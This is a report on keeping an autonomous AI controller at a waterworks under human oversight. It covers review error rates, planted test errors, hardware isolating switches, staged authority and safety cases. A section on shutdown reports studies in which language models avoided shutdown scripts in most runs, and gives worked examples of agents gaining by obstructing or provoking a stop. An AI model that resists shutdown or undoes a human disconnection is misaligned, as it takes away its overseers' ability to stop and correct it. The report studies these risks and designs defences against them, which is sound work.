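Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given task or took over later stages of the work. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently each result rose or fell as automation increased. Tau runs from −1 for a result that always falls to +1 for one that always rises, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

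| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally meant better routine work and worse recovery from failure. The workload result was mixed and narrowly missed statistical significance.

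The trade-off looked sharper in six experiments comparing systems that only analysed information with systems that also recommended or chose an action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. This supports letting a machine analyse the situation while a person chooses what to do, but the −0.90 seems to come from only two of the experiments, because the others didn't test a complete breakdown.

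Students took part in most of the 18 experiments, usually after brief training. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using such data to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because they consider the behaviour of these systems essentially unpredictable. Their objection gives the waterworks a reason to measure its own staff's performance, though it doesn't show that experienced operators would do better than the students.

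Tests with working grid operators would be more relevant, and *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to run them. A neural network advises an operator on how to keep the grid within its limits after it loses a piece of equipment. The researchers record how long the operator takes, how many changes they make and how far the grid remains outside its limits. They also use heart-rate measurements and questionnaires to assess workload and trust. The trial had one participant, so it tested the method and can't show how often operators accept bad advice. To find that out, researchers would need to include wrong recommendations and count how many of them the operators reject.

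### How many errors get past a reviewer

If a waterworks' automated systems propose 200 actions a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, they propose a wrong action every five days on average. A reviewer who catches 70% of these errors would still miss one about every 17 days, or about 22 a year.

If each of those errors stopped the pumps, the reviewer would have to catch 729 out of every 730 to meet the ten-year target. If the reviewer still caught 70%, the systems could make no more than one error in 219,000 actions. Although a reviewer can improve a fairly good system, review can't make up for a system that is hundreds of times too unreliable.

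The 70% is also unlikely to stay constant. A supervisor who reviews all 200 actions in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they can check only 48 actions, or 24%, and have to approve the rest without one.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) showed that other work can make people much worse at catching an automatic system's failures. Participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it varied, apparently because varying reliability gave them less reason to become complacent. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures efficiently in both conditions. At the waterworks, supervisors who caught 82% of wrong actions would miss one every 28 days, and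 those who caught 33% would miss one every seven or eight days.

Rare errors are also harder to catch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wrong actions at the waterworks would be rarer still, at 0.1%.

Improving a controller can make its reviewer less effective. Suppose the supplier reduces errors to one in 10,000, and the reviewer, who now sees one every 50 days, catches only 40% of them. A wrong action then gets through every 83 days. That is a fifth as often as before, but an owner who assumed the catch rate would stay at 70% would have expected one every 167 days.

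Reviewers also reject good actions. If they wrongly reject 2% of good actions, they block about four a day while catching one bad action a week. Only about one rejection in 30 is then correct, so staff may start to treat objections as a nuisance. If bad actions were ten times rarer, only about one rejection in 290 would be correct.

With a second reviewer, a wrong action would get through every 56 days if each reviewer caught 70% of wrong actions and their mistakes were independent. But two people who look at the same screen and have the same training will make many of the same mistakes, as the separately written programs did. If the second reviewer caught only 30% of what the first missed, a wrong action would get through every 24 days.

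### Making errors easier to catch

Reducing the number of reviews may help more than adding reviewers. Suppose only ten of the 200 daily actions could cause serious harm. A reviewer who checked only those would have 48 minutes for each. At the same error rate, there would be one error among these actions every 100 days, and a reviewer who caught 90% of them would miss one about every 2.7 years. That still falls short of the ten-year target, so fixed limits and devices such as the float switch would have to stop most of the remaining errors. The plan also depends on choosing the right ten, which is difficult because a routine pump command can become dangerous when the other pump is under repair.

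#### Independent instruments

Reviewers need some information that doesn't come through the controller. Bainbridge supports wiring the displays for a plant's main measurements directly to its instruments, and using software displays for the finer detail. When FirstEnergy's computers failed in 2003, several paper charts that depended on them drew flat lines, and nobody seems to have noticed. The instruments also have to measure the right things. A few of FirstEnergy's directly wired charts kept working, but they mainly showed frequency, which stayed normal until the cascade was under way. For the waterworks, a mechanical tank gauge and a pressure gauge on the main pipe into town would be more useful than a second screen connected to the controller.

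Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks slowly, the controller may keep the pressure normal by running the pumps harder until they reach their limit. Operators should therefore see how hard the pumps are working as well as the pressure.

#### Few alarms, in order of urgency

While FirstEnergy had no alarms, MISO had so many warnings that they weren't useful. One of MISO's programs showed several hundred possible violations at about 15:00. MISO's screens also showed that switches had opened on FirstEnergy's lines, but operators had to look up which line each switch belonged to, and they missed these reports.

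The waterworks should group alarms by cause and rank them by how soon someone must act. A generator failure might set off 40 warnings about voltage, pumps and pressure. The operator needs to see in one message which generator has failed, whether the other has taken the load, and how many hours of water remain.

#### Planted test errors

Managers can estimate a reviewer's catch rate by adding deliberate errors to the review queue. At the waterworks, only about six real errors would reach the reviewer each month, and nobody would know about the ones the reviewer missed. Planting two errors a day would add about 60 known cases a month. If the reviewer caught 42 of 60, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a plausible range of about 57% to 80%.

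Planted errors also make wrong actions more common, which should help reviewers stay alert. But Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing the computer's failure rate, because operators will stop trusting the computer. Managers can reduce that risk by telling reviewers that some errors are planted and identifying each one soon after the reviewer's decision. The tests should be permanent, since the catch rate may drop when they stop. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who spots a command to run a pump at ten times its maximum speed may still miss a plausible command based on yesterday's tank level.

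A planted error must never reach the equipment, even if the reviewer approves it. These tests are safest on a copy of the review system that has no connection to the pumps. But if reviewers could tell the copy from the real system, the results would overstate how well they catch errors.

#### Time to think

The controller should request a decision while there is still time to make one. If it predicts at noon that the town will run short of water at six, it should prompt the reviewer at noon to choose which district to cut off, and update the prompt if the forecast changes. It should also show the predicted outcome of each option, including doing nothing. For some decisions, the reviewer could write down a choice before seeing the controller's recommendation. This takes longer, but it shows whether the reviewer is making a judgement or simply agreeing.

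Bainbridge adds that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a pace they can follow, even if others would be technically more efficient. An owner may therefore have to accept a slightly more expensive pumping schedule because staff can understand it.

### Whether a human approver is worth the delay

Critics of human approval say it mainly adds delay and provides someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A night-shift operator who approves 200 actions in a row could easily end up in that position. Legal duties of oversight can make this worse if an owner can meet them with just a signature.

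The figures for routine actions support the critics. With one error in 1,000 actions and a 70% catch rate, the reviewer checks about 1,430 actions for each error caught, which takes 57 hours at 2.4 minutes per action. The reviewer also blocks about 29 good actions for each bad one. Requiring approval therefore makes the waterworks less safe if blocking a good action does more than one twenty-ninth as much harm as allowing a bad one, even before counting the delay.

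Evidence also suggests that experts can help identify which of a machine's decisions need a closer look. *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) describes how researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a machine-learning program trained on data from the eastern US grid. Scores based on experts' judgement predicted aspects of the program's behaviour that its own confidence scores could not. The article doesn't report how large the improvement was.

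Keeping the final decision can also keep a person more alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared ways of dividing a simulated flying task between pilot and computer. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left them to decide whether to fire than when the computer did everything. A weapons task is very different from running a waterworks, but the result suggests that involving a person in a decision can have benefits as well as slowing things down.

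The critics are therefore right about frequent, fast decisions, for which fixed limits and later review work better than approval. Approval is more useful for a few slow decisions with serious consequences, such as cutting off a district or changing a protection setting. The approver still needs independent information, enough time, and the authority to refuse without having to justify the delay to a manager afterwards. The owner can check whether approval is working by looking at how many of the planted errors the approver accepted. If the approver accepted nearly all of them, the owner should not count that person as a safeguard in the reliability calculation.

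## Stopping the system and running without it

If the controller keeps making mistakes, refusing individual actions does little good, and the owner has to stop the controller and run the waterworks some other way. The last resort with most machines is to cut the electricity, which works whatever the software is doing. This is less dependable at a plant that generates its own power and repairs its own faults.

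### Why cutting the power may not be enough

The argument runs as follows:

1. A controller needs electricity, so removing all of it stops the controller even if the software no longer responds to commands.
2. A self-supplied system has several sources of electricity and switches between them. If the utility opens the grid connection, the generators and batteries take over, as their designers intended.
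3. Automatic repair treats a missing supply as a fault. A system that can restart machines and reroute power may therefore reverse a disconnection that somebody made on purpose.
4. Cutting one supply is therefore not a reliable way to stop the system. People have to remove every source at once, or use a switch that the controller can neither operate nor bypass.

This can happen even if nothing in the software is designed to resist being stopped. The reason for stopping may also be ordinary, such as a frozen sensor, a bad update or an intruder. But AI agents that act outside their authorised scope make a dependable stop more important.

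Today's systems still need people to deliver fuel, supply parts and do heavy repairs, so people could in principle stop them by withholding that help, but too slowly for an emergency. If the waterworks stores five days of fuel, the generators would run for five days after deliveries stopped, whereas a controller that leaves the pumps off can empty a full water tank in ten hours. Withholding repairs would usually take longer, because the two generators would last about 1,500 hours, or two months, without them. Withholding fuel wouldn't stop solar panels. Both methods would also eventually cut off the town's water.

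| Way of stopping | What it stops | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Software command | The controller's decisions | Frozen software, or another program that restarts the controller |
| Opening the grid connection | The grid supply | The plant's own generators and batteries |
| Withholding fuel | The whole plant, after some days | Solar panels |
| Emergency stop on one pump | That pump | The controller starts the other pump |
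| Isolating switch on the controller | The controller alone | A battery wired past the switch, or a copy of the software elsewhere |

The isolating switch comes closest to what the owner needs, because it can stop the controller without stopping the pumps.

### Why a blacked-out waterworks is not safe

A safe state is a condition a system can enter without causing serious harm. A factory saw reaches one when it stops turning, but a waterworks that loses power does not, because its tank drains, hydrants run dry, and dirty water can seep into the pipes once the pressure drops.

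Shortly before 6 a.m. on 6 January 2025, a winter storm cut the main power feed to the water treatment plant in Richmond, Virginia, and the equipment that should have switched the plant to its second feed failed. Axios' *Timeline* (2025) reports that a backup battery lasted only 45 minutes. An electrician connected the second feed by hand by 7:30, but the plant's control computer had already crashed when the battery ran out. WaterISAC's *After-Action Report from the City of Richmond's Recent Water Crisis* describes how valves that needed power to close stayed open and the basement flooded. The flood damaged equipment and slowed the recovery, and the city went without usable water for nearly a week.

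The state's review identified poorly maintained batteries as the root cause, according to The Richmonder's *State will put Richmond water plant on corrective plan*. The city's consultants instead described a chain reaction that began with the power failure. The electricity came back within two hours, but that did not restore the water supply.

At the waterworks in the worked example, everything can be switched off safely for a limited time. If the tank is full and loses 10% of its capacity an hour, the town has eight hours before the level reaches the 20% reserved for firefighting. If the tank is at 27%, the town has 42 minutes. Staff should therefore fill the tank before a planned stop, and an emergency stop has to leave something running the pumps.

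### How spacecraft retreat and wait

Spacecraft also manage their own power and faults, far from any technician, but they can usually switch to a safe mode. In this mode, a spacecraft stops its scientific work, keeps its essential systems running and waits for instructions from Earth.

On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons probe reached Pluto, its main computer overloaded while receiving a large set of commands and compressing earlier data at the same time. The autopilot switched to the backup computer, entered safe mode and commanded the backup to contact Earth. NASA lost contact for 81 minutes. Astronomy reports that investigators found a timing flaw in the commands the ground team had sent, and no hardware or software fault on board. The recovery took three days and the mission lost 30 observations, less than 1% of the science planned for 4 to 16 July, according to I-Connect007's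 *NASA's New Horizons on Track for Pluto Flyby*.

The probe could wait because it was coasting through empty space and nobody depended on it from hour to hour. If the town's pumps were off for three days in an equivalent mode, the town would have no water for most of that time. Spacecraft can't always wait either. A lander halfway through its descent has no safe place to stop, and New Horizons would have passed Pluto on schedule whether or not its instruments were working.

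Safe mode is still a useful model because it keeps essential functions running on a simpler system. For the waterworks, that would mean keeping water in the tank by a fixed rule and giving up the fuel savings.

### Designing the stop

The owner can build such a retreat in five steps.

The learned controller should have its own circuit, so that staff can cut its power without cutting power to the pumps. If the restart plan also gives the controller a battery for recovery from a full shutdown, opening a switch upstream of that battery would not stop the controller. The switch therefore has to sit between the controller and all its power sources.

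An autonomous system should have a hand-operated isolating switch that the system cannot control. The switch should have no motor and no network connection. It should cut the controller's command lines as well as its power, since a pump may otherwise carry on with the last command it received. Engineers also have to decide what each piece of equipment does when its signal disappears.

| Equipment | When the controller's signal disappears |
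|---|---|
| Pumps | Float switches in the tank start and stop them |
| Running generator | Keeps running on its own governor |
| Stopped generator | Stays off until someone starts it by hand |
| Inlet valves | Close by spring or weight if the treatment basins are about to overflow |

A simple backup controller should be powered at all times and have its own sensors, because one that staff have to find, connect and configure will not be ready in 42 minutes. It might start the pumps at 40% and stop them at 90%, whatever the price of fuel.

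A good backup also makes people more willing to stop the main controller. If stopping causes harm *C*, and leaving a faulty controller running causes harm *H*, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds *C*/*H*. If a stop cuts off the town and does half as much harm as the fault would, staff should wait until a fault is more likely than not. If a backup limits the harm to some extra fuel use, and *C* is a hundredth of *H*, they should stop the controller once the probability of a fault exceeds 1%.

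**Automatic repair should not be able to undo a human disconnection.** The equipment must be able to distinguish a switch that tripped from one that a person opened. A software label is weak protection, because the faulty software may be what reads it. A hand switch that physically breaks the closing circuit is better, because nothing can then reconnect the controller until someone turns a key. If the controller runs partly in a data centre, a copy may start there automatically, so the owner must also block the controller's remote access to the plant.

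Staff should rehearse the stop regularly to find hidden faults in the changeover equipment. If such a fault develops once in ten years on average, the equipment will be broken about 5% of the time with yearly rehearsals and about 1.2% with quarterly ones. Staff should start with a full tank, open the switch without warning the main controller, and run the works on the simple controller for at least a day. They should also try to reconnect the main controller by every automatic route, to confirm that none works.

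Rehearsals also show how long a stop takes. Suppose the learned controller has left the pumps off and the fixed low-level rule has failed too. After the alarm sounds, the on-call engineer takes 10 minutes to answer, 30 to understand the problem, 20 to drive to the site and 5 to open the switch. The simple controller then takes 30 minutes to get the pumps running. In those 95 minutes the tank loses about 16% of its capacity. An alarm at 34% would give the engineer enough time to make a decision from home, but with a drive to the site the level would fall to about 18%, just below the firefighting reserve. For a stop by hand, the alarm has to sound at 36% or higher.

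### Whether a machine would accept being stopped

A switch that the controller can't command works regardless of how the controller chooses its actions. Researchers have also asked whether a machine could be designed to have no reason to interfere with a stop. The issue arises only for a system that can predict a shutdown and interfere with it. Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) gives the game-playing program MuZero as an example of a system that doesn't raise the issue, because it can't prevent people from shutting it down.

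#### Accepting correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. At a minimum, such a system tolerates being changed or turned off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and keeps these properties when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

It is difficult to set the right reward for a machine to shut down. Suppose an agent at the waterworks scores 100 for a normal day and 60 if someone stops it, and there is a 50% chance of a stop. Its expected score is 80. If giving up five points would let it reduce that chance to 20%, obstructing the stop would raise its expected score to 87. If a stop scored 140 instead, the agent would gain by provoking one.

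Soares and colleagues examine a method that adjusts an agent's score when someone presses its shutdown button, so that it expects the same score as it would have without the press. The agent then shuts down when told to and has no incentive to prevent or cause a shutdown. But it also has no incentive to keep the button working. If it wrote software for heavy machinery, it would not give up even a tiny amount of its score to make those machines respond to the button.

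The correction also gives the agent an incentive to arrange to be stopped whenever it has bad luck. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an expected score of 5. If it builds a device that presses the button after every tails, the button goes unpressed only after heads, so the correction is based on a score of 10 instead of 5.

None of the designs in the 2015 paper met all five of its requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to convert a goal into one that the method's developers say meets four of them, with an extension for the fifth, which concerns any new agents the system creates. The method relies on the original goal to ensure that shutting down does no harm, a further requirement that is much of the difficulty for infrastructure. Soares and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that is putting up a building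 when the stop signal arrives, since halting all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby.

#### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that tries to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the action is worth *U* to the person, acting at once has an expected value of E[*U*] and switching off is worth zero. A person who always chooses correctly approves the action only when *U* is at least zero, so proposing it has an expected value of E[max(*U*, 0)], which is at least as high as that of either alternative.

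For example, suppose *U* is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Acting at once is worth 10 on average. If the machine asks first, the person approves 60% of the time, and the approved actions are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The machine does better by leaving the off switch alone because the person's refusal is useful information.

The advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more certain of *U*. Once it is fully certain, it gains nothing by consulting the person, and it defers only if its model of the person predicts no mistakes. But a machine with too little information about what people want is not very useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available.

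The main objection is that people make mistakes. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers a machine that believes *U* lies between −10 and 90. Acting at once is worth 40, and asking a perfect judge is worth 40.5. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the machine does better by acting without asking if ε exceeds about 1.2%. The reviewer in the earlier example wrongly rejected 2% of good actions and missed 30% of bad ones. With those error rates, asking would be worth about 39.5, so this machine would act without permission.

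Neth concludes that whether the machine defers depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, which are probably as hard to specify correctly as a goal. The machine's reasoning for refusing may be sound. An autonomous car, for example, shouldn't let an unaccompanied toddler turn it off. But an owner opens the isolating switch precisely when the machine's beliefs may be wrong. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a machine that knows things the person doesn't also sometimes avoids shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational.

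#### How much evidence there is of resistance

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neither the theory nor the experiments show that people would struggle to stop a machine that was about to cause a global catastrophe. He reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to allow shutdown, o3 avoided it in 2% of runs, GPT-5 in none and Grok 4 in 72%. In a separate test by a Google DeepMind team, three leading models stopped avoiding shutdown when they were told exactly how to comply.

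This suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance, and newer models have since replaced all of these. But Thorstad is asking about existential catastrophe, and a waterworks owner has to worry about much smaller harms. A stop command that fails 2% of the time would be a poor emergency stop. With better-behaved models, the owner would be less likely to use the isolating switch but would still need to have one.

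### Running the service by hand

Stopping the controller helps only if the town can manage without it. Ukrainian distribution companies had to run part of the electricity network without their control systems on 23 December 2015, after intruders took over those systems and cut off nearly 225,000 customers. At one company, the attack disconnected 30 substations, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

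Staff drove to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the circuit breakers by hand. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that power was back everywhere within three to six hours, while the control system was still infected. The companies continued to operate under constraints afterwards. SANS warns that utilities that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their networks this way.

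The speed of manual recovery depends heavily on the number of trained people. If a crew needs an hour for each substation, including the drive, ten crews can restore 30 substations in three hours, but three crews need ten hours. A company that keeps all its manual switches but dismisses most of its crews can still recover manually, but much more slowly.

#### Missing skills

The Richmond plant had backup generators, but nobody on site when the power failed knew how to run them or how to switch the plant to its second power feed, according to consultants' findings reported by WTVR (2025). Operators also didn't know of a manual procedure for closing the valves, and the plant had no copy of its emergency manual. The case shows that having operators on site doesn't ensure that they can take over. It doesn't prove that automation erodes skill, because the staff may never have learned these tasks.

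Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade applies to the waterworks. If six operators handled all 17 unit failures a year by hand, each would get nearly three chances to practise, but they get none once the controller handles the failures. Quarterly rehearsals with two operators each would give every operator an average of 1.3 chances a year. The owner could also have staff perform some routine switchovers by hand, though this would cause a few more human errors.

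#### What the fallback costs

Keeping one person on site at all times takes slightly more than five employees, since a year has 8,760 hours and each employee works perhaps 1,700. At $100,000 each, they cost about $515,000 a year. An on-call rota, quarterly rehearsals and maintenance of the manual equipment might cost $80,000.

Suppose, without any fallback, the town would lose its water for a week once every 30 years, at a cost of $10 million. The expected loss is about $333,000 a year. Staffing the site around the clock would cost more than it could save on this risk alone. The cheaper arrangement would pay for itself if it prevented a quarter of the losses. Different figures could reverse the result, particularly if the tank held less water or the on-call engineer lived further away.

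Cutting the fallback saves money every year, but any losses may not come for decades. Richmond had been running its plant on a single feed over the winter to save money, which left it dependent on the transfer equipment that failed.

### When withdrawal is no longer practical

An owner may keep the legal right to stop a controller long after losing the practical ability to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument more broadly to economies, cultures and states. It argues that these systems serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems can't function without human work. If AI does the work instead, people lose that influence even if no AI system seizes power.

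Their account of how this happens also applies to infrastructure. Organisations that keep strict human oversight lose ground to competitors that delegate more. When people expect a task to be automated, employers and workers stop investing in the skill, which makes automation more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this cycle anticipatory disinvestment. At the waterworks, young engineers might avoid a job that seems likely to disappear, and the owner might cancel the training course because few people attend. Operators would then have no part in carrying out a dangerous plan, so they could no longer refuse to do it.

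Growth in demand can have the same effect even if nobody decides to give up the fallback. Suppose manual operation can deliver ten million litres a day and the town uses nine million. If demand grows by 3% a year and the owner expands only the automated plant, manual operation can no longer supply the whole town after four years.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The process could stop if progress stalls or a serious failure prompts owners to rebuild their fallbacks. Competition is also weaker here than in most of the economy. A town usually has only one water supplier, so the supplier can't lose customers to a rival with fewer operators, and a regulator can make it keep a fallback and let it recover the cost through water bills. The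 fallback is therefore easier to protect than in an industry where every firm has to match its cheapest competitor, although Richmond shows that a utility can face pressure to save money without a competitor.

Another reply is that people already depend on technologies they couldn't give up. No large city could go back to carrying water from wells, and few people consider its electric pumps a loss of control. But the city can replace a pump or change its supplier while the service continues. A town that stops using an autonomous controller likewise needs another way to run the works, which doesn't have to be hand-operated valves. It could use the simple controller, a rival supplier's product or trained staff, provided that the alternative doesn't depend on the controller being replaced. The owner can check whether that option still exists by measuring, during the rehearsals, what share of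 the town's normal demand the works can supply with the main controller off, and for how many days. If that share falls from 100% to 80% over a few years, the owner can still add pumps or train staff while the controller is working well.

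## Granting authority in stages and the rules that apply

The rehearsals with the main controller off also limit how much authority the owner should hand over. If the works has never performed a function without the controller, the owner has no safe way to take that function back. After a successful rehearsal, the owner can hand over authority a little at a time and withdraw it if the evidence changes.

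### Five stages of authority

The table shows how the waterworks might hand over its daily pumping schedule to the controller in stages. At the first stage, the controller only records what it would do. At the last stage, it acts alone and staff check its work afterwards.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe without acting | Simulator tests on the plant's own layout, and a check that the controller can't send commands | It sends a command | Plant engineer |
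| Advise | 300 recorded daily schedules, none of which would have used the firefighting reserve | It proposes a schedule that would have caused harm | Plant manager |
| Act after approval | Operators catch most planted errors and have rehearsed stopping the controller | It acts without approval, or operators start to miss planted errors | Plant manager |
| Act within fixed limits, with an operator able to veto | The limits and the backup work even with a frozen tank sensor | A limit fails, or the controller reaches one more than once a month | Owner, advised by an independent engineer |
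| Act with later review | A year within limits in which nobody had to step in to prevent harm | A harmful action, missing records or an overdue review | Owner, with the regulator's agreement |

The fixed limits stay in place at the last stage. Collecting the 300 schedules takes ten months. They support a claim that no more than one in 100 schedules would cause harm, provided that the ten months included conditions like those the system will face later.

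Grid operators are mostly at the early stages with learned systems. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses at the Texas grid operator. One tool forecasts battery charge and demand from large flexible customers, and the other looks for unusual market prices. The paper describes language models as promising for supporting experts but limited in reliability for critical uses.

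Each function should move through the stages separately, and some should skip a stage or stop early. A two-second generator switchover is too fast for a person to approve, so that function has to go straight from observation to supervised trials on the plant. Cutting off a district can stay at the approval stage permanently.

*Assured Autonomy*, a conceptual paper by Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), proposes that a system should gain autonomy only when each safeguard has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a named person responsible for escalation. At the waterworks, the signal might be a gap of five percentage points between the predicted and measured tank levels. The action would be to switch to the simple controller, and the duty engineer would be responsible for escalation.

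Any operator on shift should be able to reduce the controller's authority, but only the people listed in the table should be able to increase it. The supplier should not do either, because it gains from a sale.

The owner also has to decide how many errors to tolerate before moving the controller down a stage. Suppose a controller produces one schedule a day, and a bad controller produces a harmful one every 50 days on average, while a good one does so every 1,000 days. If the owner demotes a controller after one harmful schedule, the bad controller loses its authority after 50 days on average and the good one after 2.7 years. If the owner waits for three harmful schedules, the bad controller keeps its authority for 150 days on average. The stricter rule has little downside here, because after an unnecessary demotion every few years, operators just approve schedules again for a while.

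### Building a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim precise enough to be shown false, then breaks that claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence. A good case also lists the reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

Suppose the waterworks keeps a grid connection as well as its two generators. The main claim might be that the pumps will lose power no more than once in ten years on average while the controller runs its present software and switches generators on its own.

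The argument divides the allowance as follows:

- With ten-hour repairs, both generators are broken down together about 0.17 times a year. If the controller mishandles no more than one unit failure in 21, that adds about 0.83, so the works' own supply fails about once a year.
- If the grid takes over in at least 19 of every 20 such failures, the pumps lose power this way once in 20 years.
- If causes that disable both supplies, such as a flood, occur no more than once in 20 years, the total is once in ten years.

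The grid connection makes the controller's required reliability much easier to demonstrate. Without the connection, and with repairs cut to five hours, the controller could be allowed to mishandle no more than one unit failure in 1,260, which would take about ten years of daily trials to demonstrate. With the connection, the limit is one in 21, which takes 63 successful switchovers, or nine weeks of daily trials.

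| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The controller mishandles no more than one unit failure in 21 | 63 switchovers without an error | Staff tripped healthy units, so the trials included no misleading sensors |
| The grid takes over in 19 of 20 cases | 60 successful transfers, using a switch the controller can't operate | All the transfers took place in calm weather |
| Shared causes disable both supplies no more than once in 20 years | A survey of cables, fuel, flood levels and maintenance | No test can confirm the figure |
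| The tank keeps its firefighting reserve | Tests of the float switch and the fixed low-level rule | A large fire may drain the tank faster than engineers assumed |
| Staff can stop the controller and run the works | Quarterly rehearsals | The people who rehearsed may have left |
| The software in use is the software that staff tested | A daily check of the version | The supplier may run part of it on its own computers |

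The calculation leaves no margin, and a system that misses its target would still have up to a 5% chance of producing each of the two trial results. The owner should therefore work to reduce the doubts. Staff can repeat the switchovers with false sensor readings and test the transfer during a storm while the tank is full. The doubt about shared causes will remain, so the owner must decide whether to accept it or pay to reduce it, for example with a second cable route.

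Safety cases can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork and missed serious fire hazards. The waterworks should pay an engineer from outside the project to try to refute its safety case, and the owner should read the objections before the conclusion.

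#### After a software update

After each update, the supplier should list the changes, and the owner's engineer should mark which claims in the safety case they affect. A retrained scheduling model needs new simulator tests and another period of observation. A change to how the software reads sensors could affect nearly every claim.

If every update meant testing the claim about switchovers again, a controller updated every 13 weeks would spend nine of them under test and work unaided for only four. The owner can avoid this by keeping the switching program separate from the learned scheduler, so that retraining the scheduler doesn't affect it. Security fixes are harder, because postponing one may leave the plant open to attack. Staff can install an urgent fix at once and run the plant on the simple controller until the tests are complete. They should also keep the previous version so that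 they can restore it.

The owner may not notice some updates. NERC's CIP-010 standard requires electricity companies to record the configuration of important computer systems and control changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a supplier can update a model and change a tool's behaviour without altering anything in that record. The waterworks' contract should therefore fix the model version and require notice before any change.

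### What official texts require

Official texts on AI in infrastructure differ greatly in force. In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, and seven partner agencies published the most direct one, guidance on operational technology (the computers and devices that control physical equipment). It says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

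The warning is strongly worded, but it appears in a table of risks, and the document describes all its recommendations as voluntary. "Safety" here means physical safety. The warning also doesn't apply equally to every learned controller. The guidance's examples of AI in use include small predictive models inside local controllers that help balance loads or maintain a safe state. For AI that directly controls equipment, it recommends caution and limits on action without a person involved. By that standard, the AI agent at the waterworks could diagnose a fault and propose a repair but shouldn't decide the generators' protection settings.

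Several of the agencies' recommendations fit the staged approach. Owners should test first on separate equipment, then on realistic hardware outside the live plant, and only then in production. They should set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. Suppliers should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and owners should be able to switch AI features off. The agencies also advise owners to ask whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI.

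#### NERC and the electricity industry

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations. Companies don't have to follow it, and it predates most of the AI agents that suppliers now offer.

NERC's main actions in 2026 concern data centres as customers of the grid. Its May guideline on large loads is voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026), and also addresses developers and equipment makers that NERC doesn't regulate. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) describes an alert, issued at about the same time, that requires registered companies to take seven actions in response to the risks from computing loads.

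Proposed binding standards would cover computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more, Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. In mid-October 2026, the standards still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. They deal with the electricity that AI consumes and do not specify how much authority an AI controller should have on the grid.

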